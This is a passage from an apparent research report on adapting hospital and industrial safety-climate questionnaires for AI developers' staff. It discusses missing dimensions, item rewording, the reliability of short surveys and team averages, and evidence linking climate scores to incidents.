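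The developers did better on the other steps. For all five questionnaires, they drew on experts or earlier research to write the items, ran some kind of factor analysis and reported reliability. Alsalem and colleagues rated three of the studies as good and two as fair. In three of the five studies, fewer than 60% of those invited responded. Four of the five teams cited a theory, but none adequately explained how it had led to the items.

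These five questionnaires are probably among the better ones, because Alsalem and colleagues started with 3,576 papers and kept only studies that set out to develop and test a questionnaire for general hospital staff. A survey that a hospital or an AI developer writes for its own use would normally be tested far less.

A questionnaire that works well in one setting may work less well in another. Alsalem and colleagues report that versions of the Hospital Survey in China, France, Norway and the UK performed less well than the American original. Soh and colleagues gave a short form of the SAQ to nurses on 24 Australian wards and received 420 responses. Many nurses had trouble telling "strongly disagree" from "disagree". The items also distinguished poorly between good and very good climates, because too many nurses scored near the top of the scale. Soh and colleagues warn that the SAQ may miss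 small but important changes. All of these settings were hospitals, and an AI developer differs from a hospital much more than hospitals differ from one another.

### Which dimensions suit an AI developer?

The table sorts the dimensions by how much work they would need to fit an AI developer. The sorting is a judgement based on their content, not on a test with AI staff. The last column compares the dimensions with the EU's three statements, which cover comfort in raising concerns, the channels for raising them, and the safety framework.

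| Aspect of safety climate | Where it appears | At an AI developer | Do the EU's three statements cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management's priority for safety | All three | Carries over | No |
| Speaking up | All three, though not always as a separate dimension | Carries over | Yes |
| Fair treatment after mistakes | Hospital Survey, NOSACQ-50 | Carries over | No |
| Learning and feedback after incidents | Hospital Survey, NOSACQ-50 | Carries over | No |
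| Teamwork | SAQ, Hospital Survey | Carries over | No |
| Reporting incidents | Hospital Survey | Reword: models and users instead of patients | Partly (knowing the channels) |
| Handoffs | Hospital Survey | Reword: passing a model from researchers to a product team | No |
| Staffing and working conditions | SAQ, Hospital Survey | Reword: time, people and computing power for safety tests | No |
| Colleagues' acceptance of risk | NOSACQ-50 | Reword: risk to outsiders, not to oneself | No |
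| Trust in safety systems | NOSACQ-50 | Reword: model tests and the safety framework | Partly (understanding the framework) |
| Job satisfaction, stress recognition | SAQ | Leave out | No |
| Pressure from release dates | A few items | Missing as a dimension | No |
| Power to stop a training run | Nearest is empowerment in the NOSACQ-50 | Missing | No |
| Unexpected model behaviour | Nearest is incident reporting | Missing | No |

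Management's priority for safety is the topic that applies best to an AI developer, but "management" is too vague. In the version that Soh and colleagues used, some items covered the ward and the hospital separately. Only 9% of the nurses viewed hospital management favourably, although half were positive about teamwork. Engineers at an AI developer might likewise trust their team lead completely but hardly trust the executives who set release dates, so the items should specify which level of management is meant.

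Job satisfaction and stress recognition are easier to drop. Many companies already measure job satisfaction in other staff surveys. Stress recognition is whether people admit that stress affects their performance. Soh and colleagues note from earlier research that it is only weakly connected to the rest of the SAQ, and it is unclear what it measures.

The NOSACQ-50 has a less obvious problem. Kines and colleagues expect employees to feel cared for when managers look after their safety, and to repay this by working safely. At an AI developer, the people who need protection are mostly outsiders. Managers who delay a launch to protect the public do nothing for their engineers' health and may even cost the engineers a bonus. Staff might still respect such a decision, but for a different reason. The hospital questionnaires fit an AI developer better in this respect because they ask staff about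 the safety of other people.

### What is missing

The hospital questionnaires contain few items on time pressure. When Alsalem and colleagues sorted all 141 items from their five questionnaires by subject, only three were about work pressure, compared with 29 about support from top management. The NOSACQ-50 has at least two relevant items: the one in the table about breaking rules to finish on time, and one about whether management encourages staff to follow safety rules even when the schedule is tight. A developer could build a dimension on release pressure from these and add an item such as "We have enough time to look into worrying test results before a release".

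Questions about the power to stop unsafe work need new wording for training runs. In a factory or a hospital, workers can often stop an unsafe job in front of them. Stopping a training run may interrupt weeks of work by hundreds of people and leave expensive computers idle. Few employees could do this alone, so it is more useful to ask whether they could get someone to act. A draft item could read "If I saw a serious safety problem during a training run, I could quickly reach someone with the authority to pause it". A second could ask whether that person would pause it.

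Unexpected model behaviour isn't fully covered by incident reporting either. The sample item from the Hospital Survey starts with a mistake, but a model can do something alarming in a test without anyone having made a mistake. Staff may then disagree about whether there is anything to report. An item could say "When a model does something that we can't explain, we investigate before moving on". The answer options should include "I have not seen this happen", because people who never work with unreleased models can only guess.

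These items are drafts, and their wording may well change once AI staff have tried them. The three subjects might also turn out to belong to one dimension or to four.

### What the EU's three statements leave out

The three statements cover one aspect of climate properly and touch on two more. A company could score very well on all three while its managers rushed every launch, punished honest mistakes and ignored what people reported. The Code's other examples touch on some of these problems, but the company's own account of them may be the only one available.

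The most serious omission is colleagues. Kines and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Tucker and others in which support from the organisation influenced whether employees spoke up, but did so through support from their co-workers. This suggests that good reporting channels won't help much if co-workers disapprove of speaking up. An engineer may know where to report a concern and still stay silent because her team has worked for months towards a launch. The first of the three statements might pick up her reluctance, but the company couldn't learn the cause from any of them.

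### Rewording one item

The NOSACQ-50 item "We who work here break safety rules in order to complete work on time" is a good candidate for rewording. A version for an AI developer might be:

"We who work here skip or shorten required safety tests on our models in order to meet a release date."

The new version specifies the hazard, replaces general rules with something staff can observe, and changes "on time" to the deadline that matters most. It still describes what the group does rather than what one person feels, and agreeing with it is still a bad sign, so the scoring stays the same.

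The change may also have altered what the item measures. A factory worker can break a safety rule on his own, but executives may be the ones who decide to shorten a model's tests. The item belonged to a dimension about colleagues, but at an AI developer it might correlate more strongly with the items on management. Factor analysis would show whether it does, if enough people answered. The company would first need to ask people who test models whether the item is relevant, and listen to a few employees as they answer it. Some may wonder what counts as "required" if the safety framework lets managers choose the tests. Security staff who don't work on releases will need a way to say so. The company would also need to recompute the alpha of the whole dimension and its stability over time.

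The company could no longer compare its results on this item with those of other organisations. NFA asks translators of the NOSACQ-50 to preserve the exact meaning of its questions so that results remain comparable, and replacing general rules with model tests changes that meaning. The company also could not apply the 3.30 threshold to a dimension with several new items.

A smaller change is to keep the original wording and add an explanation. *Teamwork and Safety Climate in Homecare* kept an item about "production" and added in brackets that this meant efficiency in medical care and services. All seven dimensions then had alphas above 0.7. An AI developer could write "safety rules (for example, required tests of our models)". This keeps the questionnaire closer to the one used in earlier studies, but it works only where the original item makes sense, so it can't turn an item about workers'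 injuries into one about model behaviour.

### How much work an adaptation takes

The home-care project shows what a thorough adaptation involves. Martins and colleagues began with 42 items on 12 dimensions. They consulted ten experts in two rounds and interviewed three of them, then translated the questionnaire, had nine experts check it and tried it out on eight workers. They did much more than replace "patient" with "client". For example, an item on managers walking around made no sense for staff who work in clients' homes, and they added items on the information that gets lost when a client sees many different carers. The final questionnaire has 52 items on 13 dimensions and takes 15 to 20 minutes to answer.

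For the main survey, Martins and colleagues wanted ten respondents for each of the 56 items they were testing, 560 in total. They invited 1,609 people and got 674 replies, 672 of them usable. They mention that even this may be too few by newer standards. By the same rule, an AI developer with a 50-item questionnaire would need 500 responses, which means inviting about 1,200 people at the same response rate. The largest developers could do this, but a company with 300 employees would have too few responses even if everyone replied.

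Martins and colleagues found that three dimensions, on management support, organisational learning and the overall impression of safety, overlapped so much that they may not be separate. The researchers had also expected staff without direct client contact to give higher scores, but the difference was small enough to be chance. They recommend a retest. Their study covered only two home-care agencies, so they could not check whether the dimensions describe differences between organisations. An AI developer would have similar trouble checking for differences between its teams. The SAQ study had 203 clinical areas with about 53 respondents each, and hardly any AI company has that many teams of that size.

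Writing a new questionnaire takes even more people. Akben and Coyne used 199 sets of expert ratings and surveyed almost 1,200 leaders recruited through the paid research site Prolific. They split the 180 items between three surveys, so no leader answered all of them. Sites like Prolific probably reach very few people who train large AI models, so anyone writing a safety-climate questionnaire for AI developers would have to recruit respondents inside the companies.

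An AI developer can't use the finished measure as it is. Some of its subjects look promising, such as whether leaders make it safe to question what an AI system produces, and whether they enforce ethical limits when this is costly. But the items are about leading people who work with AI and don't cover the risks of building it. In addition, leaders filled in the surveys, whereas safety climate depends on what their staff perceive. Akben and Coyne have not published the wording of the items, so a company can't simply reuse the useful ones.

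Developers could pool their responses. If five companies gave the same 50-item questionnaire to their staff and each got 100 responses, together they would have the 500 that the ten-to-one rule requires. They would first have to agree on the wording and on an outside party to hold the data, since few developers would want a competitor to see, for example, that their engineers skip safety tests.

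## How much precision is lost with fewer questions?

Cutting a questionnaire from 24 items to three makes an individual employee's score far less reliable. A large team's average is less affected, because random errors in people's answers partly cancel out. Companies mostly report averages, so they usually lose less precision than the standard formula predicts, although a badly chosen item can undo this advantage.

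### One person's score

The standard formula is the Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original questionnaire, and k is the new number of items divided by the old. Suppose 24 items on safety climate at an AI developer have a reliability of 0.90. Cutting them to three makes k 3/24, or 0.125. The top of the fraction is then 0.125 × 0.90 = 0.1125 and the bottom is 1 − 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.2125, so the new reliability is about 0.53. For a single item it is about 0.27. Random error therefore accounts for 10% of the variation between employees' scores with 24 items, 47% with three and 73% with one.

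The first few items add the most reliability. In the same example, going from one item to six raises reliability from 0.27 to 0.69, while going from 12 to 24 raises it only from 0.82 to 0.90.

The predictions in the table come from the Spearman–Brown formula, which assumes that every item measures the same thing equally well and that the random errors in one item are unrelated to those in another. Real items differ, so a short form can do better or worse than predicted. Hahn and Murphy's hospital data can be used to check the predictions, because the same people answered all 16 original items, including the six in the short form.

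| Group | Alpha, 16 items | Predicted for 6 items | Actual, 6 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, hospital 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Nurses, hospital 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Nurses, hospital 3 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Technologists, hospital 1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Technologists, hospital 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Physicians, hospital 3 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The six items did better than predicted in five of the six groups, probably because Hahn and Murphy picked the items most strongly linked to their dimension, and half of the six came from the same dimension. A company that dropped ten items at random would likely get results closer to the predicted figures.

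Factors other than length also affect alpha. At the two nuclear sites, six items with more general wording had alphas from 0.84 to 0.92, higher than in most of the hospital groups. The sites also used a five-point scale instead of a four-point one and had different kinds of staff, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the wording.

### Choosing items by how much they tell

*An Item-Response Theory Approach to Safety Climate Measurement* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2017) shortened a widely used 32-item questionnaire by Zohar and Luria, in which half the items are about top management and half about the direct supervisor. It used answers from 29,179 frontline workers at 46 companies, in industries such as manufacturing, construction and transport.

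Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate how likely a person with a given view of the safety climate is to choose each answer to a survey item. An item's discrimination is how sharply people's answers change as their view of the climate improves. Its thresholds are the points at which people move from one answer to the next, so an item with five possible answers has four thresholds. Discrimination and thresholds together determine the item's information, or how precisely it separates people with different views.

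Huang and colleagues added up the information from all 16 items in each half of the questionnaire. For one short version, they kept every item that supplied more than an equal share (6.25%) of its half's total. For a still shorter version, they took the most informative items until they had at least 30% of that total.

| Version | Items | Information kept | Alpha | Correlation with all 16 items |
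|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top management, longer | 8 | 57% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Top management, shorter | 4 | 30% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Supervisor, longer | 11 | 78% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Supervisor, shorter | 4 | 31% | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Four average items would have kept 25% of the information, so careful selection gained only five or six percentage points. Selection matters more for a one-item survey, because the best supervisor item supplied 8.3% of the information and the worst 2.7%. A company that picks an item by guesswork can't know how informative it is.

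The shortest versions lose more precision than you would expect from their high alphas. The typical error in a person's score is inversely proportional to the square root of the information the questions provide, so a version with 30% of the full questionnaire's information has errors about 1.8 times as large.

The correlations in the last column are also inflated, because the full score includes every item in the short version. If 16 interchangeable items have a reliability of 0.92, any four of them would correlate at about 0.90 with the total of all 16, but at only about 0.83 with the total of 16 new items of the same kind. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.93 between Hahn and Murphy's short form and their 16 items.

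Huang and colleagues checked that their choice of items was stable by splitting the respondents at random into two halves and repeating the analysis in each, which produced the same items. But nobody answered the short versions separately from the full questionnaire, and there were no data on accidents, so any link to outcomes rests on earlier studies of the full version. Like the SAQ in Australia, both the full and short versions were also poor at distinguishing between the best climates, here the top fifth of companies.

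Selecting items by statistics alone can also narrow the range of topics a survey covers. At an AI developer, items on release pressure might correlate only loosely with those on managers' attitudes, and a rule that favours items with high discrimination would then tend to drop the release-pressure items. Hahn and Murphy avoided this by including at least one item on each of their four dimensions. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Safety Climate Impacts Truck Driver Injuries* (2014) describes a six-question scale that covers the same four dimensions and was answered by 2,189 truck drivers.

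Some evidence also suggests that a short scale can work the same way in different companies. *External validity of a generic safety climate scale for lone workers* found this for a 12-item scale at 11 companies in trucking, electricity supply and cable television. AI developers differ from these industries much more than the industries differ from one another, so the scale would need to be tested separately at AI developers.

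### When there is no alpha, or a low one

Alpha is calculated from the correlations between items, so a single item has no alpha. The 0.27 in the first example is a projection from a longer questionnaire. Researchers have to ask the same people twice to measure the reliability of one item directly.

Ramkissoon, Smith and Oudyk (2019), in *Dissecting the effect of workplace exposures on workers’ rating of psychological health and safety*, asked an online panel of Canadian workers, "How would you rate the psychological health and safety climate in your workplace?" The seven possible answers ranged from "healthy/supportive" to "toxic". The researchers asked again after a median of 18 days and used the answers of 91 people whose jobs had not changed. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of answers agreed, was 0.80. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly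 be between about 0.72 and 0.87.

That is much higher than 0.27, but the two figures measure different things. The Spearman–Brown figure shows how well one question stands in for all the others the company could have asked, while a retest shows whether people give the same answer to the same question again. Someone who reads a question in an unusual way will probably read it the same way two weeks later, which makes the answers more consistent but not more accurate. Some people may also have remembered their first answer.

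The Canadian question was about whether the workplace is good for people's mental health, which employees experience every day. An AI engineer's opinion on whether the company would delay a dangerous model may be less settled, so it could change more between two surveys.

The study also shows that a single overall question reflects some aspects of working life more than others. Ramkissoon and colleagues compared answers to the overall question with scores on many of these aspects. Trust in management and fairness were most strongly linked to the overall rating. Work pace had the weakest link, which almost disappeared when they adjusted for the other aspects. A single question about the "overall safety climate" at an AI developer might similarly reflect how much staff trust the executives but miss most of the pressure from release dates.

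With several items, a company can calculate alpha, but it may be low because the items measure different behaviors. For example, three items might cover whether staff lock their screens, keep model files on secure servers and report suspicious emails. An engineer who does one of these may not do the others, so the items would correlate weakly even if every answer were accurate. Cortina (1993) calculated alpha for hypothetical tests and showed that it depends on the number of dimensions as well as the number of items. For a broad checklist like this, the company should report each item separately instead of adding more items about screens to raise alpha.

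A survey of cybersecurity culture shows how hard it is to tell breadth from poor measurement. In *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture*, Bach and Kaiser (2026) surveyed a global organisation that provides services to operators of critical infrastructure. Of 21,148 employees and contractors, 6,502 responded (31%). The survey combined parts of two validated questionnaires with new items on governance and leadership. Its 35 items covered nine dimensions, with alphas from 0.23 to 0.67, all below the usual minimum of 0.7.

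Bach and Kaiser attribute the low alphas to strict limits on length, which were meant to save working time and encourage people to respond. Length can't be the whole explanation, because six items on email use had an alpha of 0.41 while three on leadership had 0.59. By the Spearman–Brown formula, leadership would need about five items to reach 0.70. The three items on social media, which had the lowest alpha, would need about 24, more than most companies would ask on that topic even without a limit on length.

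One likely cause is breadth, because the validated questionnaire behind most of the dimensions mixes knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. Another is that nearly everybody gave the same answers on some subjects, which tends to lower correlations between items. The median score for password management, for example, was 5 out of 5. The cuts to the questionnaire may also have contributed, because the project team, subject experts and managers removed items they considered redundant or less relevant, apparently without statistics on how consistent the remaining items were with each other.

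Low alphas also weaken the evidence for the survey's main conclusion, that the culture was broadly consistent, with small to moderate differences between groups of staff. Effect sizes compare the gap between groups with the spread of individual scores, and random error widens that spread. At a reliability of 0.23, a true gap of half a standard deviation would appear as about a quarter of one. The groups may well be similar, but scales this noisy could also make different groups look similar.

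### Why team averages lose less

A single engineer might tick "disagree" because she misread an item or had a bad morning. Among 100 engineers, such errors largely cancel out. Brennan (1993), in *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores*, gives a formula for the reliability of a group's average. For teams, it can be written like this:

reliability of a team mean = T / (T + I/m + P/n + E/(nm))

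The number of items is m and the number of respondents in each team is n. The other letters are variances, which measure how widely scores are spread:

- T is how much teams truly differ in their overall safety climate.
- I is how much the differences between teams depend on the item. For example, a security team that never works on releases may score normally on most items but oddly on one about release dates.
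- P is how much people in the same team differ from one another.
- E is everything else, including careless answers.

As an illustration, let T be 0.10, I 0.05, P 0.30 and E 0.60, with 100 respondents per team. For one item, the denominator is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.003 + 0.006 = 0.159, so the reliability is about 0.63. With 24 items it is about 0.95. If I is zero, so that every item ranks the teams the same way apart from random error, one item gives a reliability of about 0.92. The table, which is also illustrative, adds results for three items, for a team of 10, and for the reliability of one person's score with the same variances.

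| Items | One person's score | Mean of a team of 10 | Mean of a team of 100 | Team of 100, with I at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Cutting a questionnaire from 24 items to three reduces precision much less for a large team's average than for one person's score. In a team of 10, the small number of people also limits precision, and the average's reliability is only 0.74 even with 24 items. Many teams at AI developers are about this size, so a longer questionnaire alone would not make their averages reliable.

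With 24 items, the average for the team of 10 is less reliable than one person's score, contrary to the common belief that group averages are more reliable. Brennan shows that this can happen because differences between people are what an individual score is meant to measure, but they add error to a team's average. In his first example, students in 15 physics classes rated their teachers on eight items. With 20 students per class, the reliability was 0.83 for individual students' ratings and 0.65 for the class averages.

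More respondents can't make up for an unrepresentative item. In the illustration, the term I/m doesn't depend on n, so with one item it stays at 0.05 however many people answer. Going from 100 to 10,000 respondents per team would raise the reliability only from 0.63 to 0.67, while adding two items would raise it to 0.82 with the original 100.

These results depend heavily on the size of I compared with T, and there seem to be no published figures for staff at AI developers. In the illustration, I is half of T. In Brennan's three data sets, I was slightly over half of T for a mathematics test, equal to T for a set of science tasks, and well above T for ratings of physics teachers. With these variances, the reliability of a single item could not exceed about 0.64, 0.50 and 0.38 respectively, even with unlimited respondents. School tests and course ratings differ greatly from safety climate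 surveys, but they give no reason to assume that I is zero.

*Estimating the Reliability of Aggregate-Level Variables Based on Individual-Level Characteristics* (O'Brien, 1990) points out that researchers seldom check the reliability of averages for organisations, and shows how to estimate it from data they normally collect. An AI developer that had once given a full questionnaire to many teams could estimate all four variances instead of guessing them, then work out how many items its quarterly survey needs. Hahn and Murphy tested their short form only on individuals' scores and recommended testing it with workgroups, the use that matters most here.

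I does no harm in one case, when the items are fixed. Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* distinguishes fixed items, which are the only items of interest, from items sampled from a much larger set. Suppose a developer wants to know only whether staff have held back a concern about a model in the past six months. That question doesn't have to represent a larger set, so a difference between teams on it is a real difference. In the illustration, one item then has a reliability of about 0.94. However, it would be wrong to call the result a score for the company's safety climate.

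### How much depends on the item

The choice of item affects the level of a score even more visibly than it affects comparisons between teams. Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues (2022), in *Safety climate in hospitals*, gave a 19-item questionnaire to nurses and midwives at an Austrian hospital company. Five of the items show how differently the same 713 people could answer:

| Item (shortened) | Mean, from 1 to 5 | Unfavourable answers | No usable answer |
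|---|---|---|---|
| Staff here take responsibility for patient safety | 4.64 | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| I know the proper channels for questions about patient safety | 4.55 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Colleagues encourage me to report safety concerns | 4.23 | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Senior leaders listen to me and care about my concerns | 3.55 | 26.3% | 6.2% |
| Management does not knowingly compromise safety for productivity | 3.44 | 32.9% | 21.9% |

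If the company had asked only about the channels, it could have reported that hardly anybody was dissatisfied. If it had used only the productivity item, it would have found that a third of respondents thought badly of management. Both figures would have been correct, but neither describes the climate as a whole. The average over all 19 items was 4.09.

The item on channels closely resembles the second of the EU's three statements, which asks whether staff know how to raise concerns. In Austria it was among the easiest items to agree with. The main problems were whether leaders listened and whether they put productivity first, and none of the three statements covers either. Only 19% of those invited took part, and staff at AI developers may be less familiar with their reporting channels than nurses are, but an AI company could plausibly show the same pattern.

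Comparisons between teams avoid part of this problem. If every team answers the same easy item, all their scores rise together and the gaps between them remain. But if companies choose different items, one might report 95% favourable and another 65% simply because the first asked whether staff take responsibility and the second asked about productivity.

Missing answers are a further risk for short surveys. A person who skips one item in a 19-item questionnaire can still be scored on the other 18, whereas skipping the question in a one-item survey removes them from the results. Many answers on productivity were missing, so if the company had asked only about that, it would have lost more than a fifth of its already small number of respondents.

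### Noise in the trend

A pulse survey is mainly useful for spotting change, but small teams produce large swings by chance. Suppose 80% of respondents answer an item favourably in each of two independent samples of n people. In 95% of such cases, the difference between the two results will be smaller than this margin:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With 60 people in each sample, the margin is about 14 percentage points, and with 450 it is about 5. These figures are also illustrative, but they apply to any item at this level. If an AI developer surveys a fresh random sample of 60 people each quarter from a research group of several hundred, a fall from 80% to 70% could easily be chance. With samples of 450, the same fall would be good evidence that something had changed.

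Even with the correct margin, some false alarms will occur. A company that tracks 10 items in 12 teams makes 120 comparisons each quarter. If nothing had changed, about six would still exceed the margin by chance. About three of those would be drops, and managers who demanded an explanation for each would be asking for reasons behind random variation.

The margin is narrower when almost everyone in a team responds, because the result then depends little on who happened to take part. If 60 of a team's 64 members answer both times, the usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 − 60/64), or 0.25, which reduces it from 14 points to less than 4.

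This correction is justified only if the company wants to describe the people currently in the team. Brennan makes a similar distinction for schools. Pupils in a given year are a sample of all those who pass through the school, so a judgement on its teaching has to allow for an unusually strong or weak year. A director at an AI developer might want to know whether a new manager has improved the team's safety climate. If ten people have left and ten have joined since the last survey, the score may have risen because the newcomers are more optimistic. The wider margin is then more appropriate, even if everyone answered.

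Formulas for random samples also work only if the four people who didn't reply are missing by chance. Of the 60 who answered, 48 (80%) gave a favourable answer. If the other four kept quiet because they were afraid to criticise their manager, the true share is 48 out of 64, or 75%.

People also change their answers for no particular reason, and surveying everyone doesn't prevent this. If favourable and unfavourable answers had a retest correlation of 0.80, the figure for the Canadian question, these changes would give a team of 60 a margin of error of about 6 points even if everyone answered. The real margin could easily be wider, because reducing seven possible answers to two discards information.

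Averaging the answers to several questions reduces the effect of these random changes of mind, which is one reason to ask three or four questions instead of one. Pooling surveys also improves precision. If a large department surveys 60 different people each quarter, it gets 240 responses a year, and the margin of error for a year-to-year change falls to about 7 points.

An unusual item distorts a trend less than it distorts a ranking. If security staff always score low on a question about release dates, the low score appears in both quarters and doesn't affect the difference between them. But the item can detect only changes in its own subject. A company that asks each quarter whether staff know the reporting channels could track that score precisely and never notice that managers had stopped listening.

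## Do the scores say anything about actual safety?

In other industries, workplaces with higher safety climate scores tend to have fewer accidents afterwards. The link is modest, and accidents probably lower the scores too, so a low score may partly reflect earlier accidents. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test at an AI developer.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that the scores are valid would be that low-scoring teams later have more incidents than high-scoring ones. The incidents have to come after the survey, because staff who have just been through one may rate their team lower as a result.

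The scores should also separate teams that clearly differ, so a team that postponed two launches over bad test results should outscore one that skipped the tests. But some differences in scores have nothing to do with safety. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always have a more positive view of safety culture than the people who do the work. A team with many managers could therefore outscore one with few, even if both worked equally safely.

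Finally, the score should measure more than job satisfaction. Suppose that across teams, satisfaction has a correlation of −0.35 with incidents (happier teams have fewer) and 0.7 with safety climate. Climate would then have a correlation of about 0.7 × −0.35 = −0.245 with incidents through satisfaction alone. If the company found a correlation of −0.25, its safety questions would add almost no information about incidents beyond its satisfaction survey.

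### Climate and injuries

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis combining the results of many earlier studies. It separates studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted injuries before it. Earlier researchers had usually treated both as tests of whether climate affects injuries, but Beus and colleagues argue that studies counting injuries before the survey test whether injuries affect climate.

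| What the studies compared | Results combined | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A group's climate score and its later injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
| A group's earlier injuries and its climate score | 10 | −0.29 |
| A person's earlier injuries and that person's climate score | 32 | −0.16 |

The difference between −0.24 and −0.29 is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger. The evidence that injuries change climate is also inconclusive, because a climate that had been poor for years could explain both the earlier injuries and the low score.

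A correlation of −0.24 means climate scores account for about 6% of the differences in injuries between groups. If both followed a bell curve, about 58% of the groups with below-average climate would have more injuries than average, compared with 42% of the groups with above-average climate. That is useful to a regulator with hundreds of workplaces to inspect and too few inspectors, but it's a weak basis for judging one team.

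The link also varies a lot between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between safety climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so climate may predict injuries well in some workplaces and not at all in others. Nobody knows where an AI developer would fall in that range.

Other meta-analyses point in the same direction. Beus and colleagues cite Clarke (2006), who found a stronger correlation with later injuries (−0.33) than with earlier ones (−0.22), but she had combined individuals' scores with groups' scores. They also cite Christian and others (2009), who found that group climate was more strongly linked to injuries than individual perceptions were. He et al. (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, cite both of the later meta-analyses when they call safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. That seems a fair description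 of the link's direction, but not of its size.

Beus and colleagues found that the link between safety climate and later injuries was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer period, possibly because the climate had changed in the meantime. The average period was about nine months, and there were only 11 results. If the same is true of AI developers, where teams change quickly, a score from January may be a poor guide to incidents in December, which is a reason to survey often. Frequent surveys would also help show whether a team's score fell before an incident or only after it, which a yearly survey usually can't.

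The correlation with injuries also depended on what the questions asked. Management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, and it was the only dimension for which the estimated range across settings excluded zero. Items about how dangerous the job is were strongly linked to earlier injuries, but Beus and colleagues don't count them as safety climate, because some jobs are dangerous however well managers run them. An AI developer could easily make the mistake of counting an item such as "Our models could cause serious harm" as a measure of climate. Teams with the most capable models would agree with it more often and might also have more incidents, whatever their climate.

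### The US nuclear study

The worst accidents at nuclear plants, as at AI developers, are far too rare to compare with survey scores. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) instead compared the scores with smaller, more frequent events. They surveyed staff at 63 US nuclear sites, 97% of those in operation. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people per site, and 48% responded, for an average of 46 usable responses per site.

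They then compared each site's average on 60 items with 11 performance measures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, and from an industry body. The measures included unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspection findings, human errors and staff complaints to the NRC. Nearly all the performance data came from sources other than the survey's respondents, which makes the study much stronger than one that asks the same people about both safety culture and performance.

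Sites with higher scores generally performed better. The correlation was statistically significant for six of the 11 measures in 2010, the year of the survey, and for seven in 2011. If scores had no link to performance, about one of these 22 correlations would be significant by chance. The average correlation was about −0.26 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011, so scores were about as closely linked to performance the following year as in the year of the survey.

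Each correlation is still uncertain because there were only 63 sites. The correlation of −0.27 for unplanned shutdowns in 2011, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.49. The 2011 figures also don't prove that a poor safety climate came before the problems. Faulty equipment could have caused trouble at a site in early 2010, lowered its scores that summer, and caused more trouble in 2011.

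The score may also partly measure how well a site is run in general. Its strongest correlation in 2011 (−0.45) was with chemical impurities in the plant's systems, which Morrow and colleagues treat as a possible sign of poor housekeeping. It also correlated with lost power production (−0.31). The survey's nine dimensions did not include job satisfaction, so the results can't rule out that contented staff at well-run plants rated everything higher.

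The correlation between survey scores and workers' injuries was 0.01 in 2010 and −0.25 in 2011, and neither figure was significant. This isn't surprising, because the survey was mainly about nuclear safety. The result suggests that an AI developer shouldn't expect a survey about dangerous models to predict, for example, thefts of model files.

### Do short scales predict less well?

A less reliable score has a weaker correlation with everything, including incidents. The standard formula is:

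expected correlation = true correlation × √reliability

In the earlier illustration with teams of 100, a team's average had a reliability of 0.95 with 24 items, 0.82 with three and 0.63 with one. If the true correlation with incidents were −0.30, the company would expect to observe correlations of about −0.29, −0.27 and −0.24, respectively. So shortening the survey loses little predictive power for large teams, as long as the remaining items represent safety climate as a whole.

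Morrow and colleagues' results let readers compare short scales with the complete survey. The table shows the correlations for 2011. The last column is the simple average over all 11 measures.

| Part of the survey | Items | Complaints to the NRC | Level of NRC oversight | Average of 11 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete survey | 60 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Management commitment | 20 | −0.38 | −0.29 | −0.27 |
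| Questioning attitude | 6 | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Decision-making | 5 | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 6 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Priority of safety | 4 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Training quality | 3 | −0.07 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Personal responsibility | 3 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.12 |

Five or six well-chosen items did as well as all 60, which supports using short surveys, with some reservations. Respondents answered these items as part of a much longer questionnaire and might have answered differently if asked only five. Picking the best scales is also easy once the results are known. With 63 sites, the difference between −0.28 and −0.22 could be chance.

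Personal responsibility did badly because hardly anyone disagrees with items such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average for its three items was 6.54 out of 7, and sites barely differed. Based on the published statistics, the reliability of a site's average was about 0.30, compared with 0.73 for the complete survey. An AI developer can avoid this problem by leaving out items such as "I take the safety of our models seriously", which would probably fail in the same way.

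The scale closest to the EU's three statements is willingness to raise concerns. It was linked to performance, but somewhat less strongly than the full survey was. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* explains that an environment where staff can raise concerns without fear is an important part of safety culture, but not the same thing.

### Can one question be enough?

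Neither of these sources tested a single question against later incidents. The shortest scales in the nuclear study had three items, as did the shortest of the 29 questionnaires whose content Beus and colleagues checked. The case for a single question therefore has to rest on less direct evidence.

The case for asking a single question is strongest when the question is about something concrete. "Did your team skip a required safety test before its last release?" means the same thing to everyone who was involved. Asking it in four other ways would mostly annoy people, and wouldn't help those who don't know the answer. A company would also want to act on the answer itself, without combining it with other answers.

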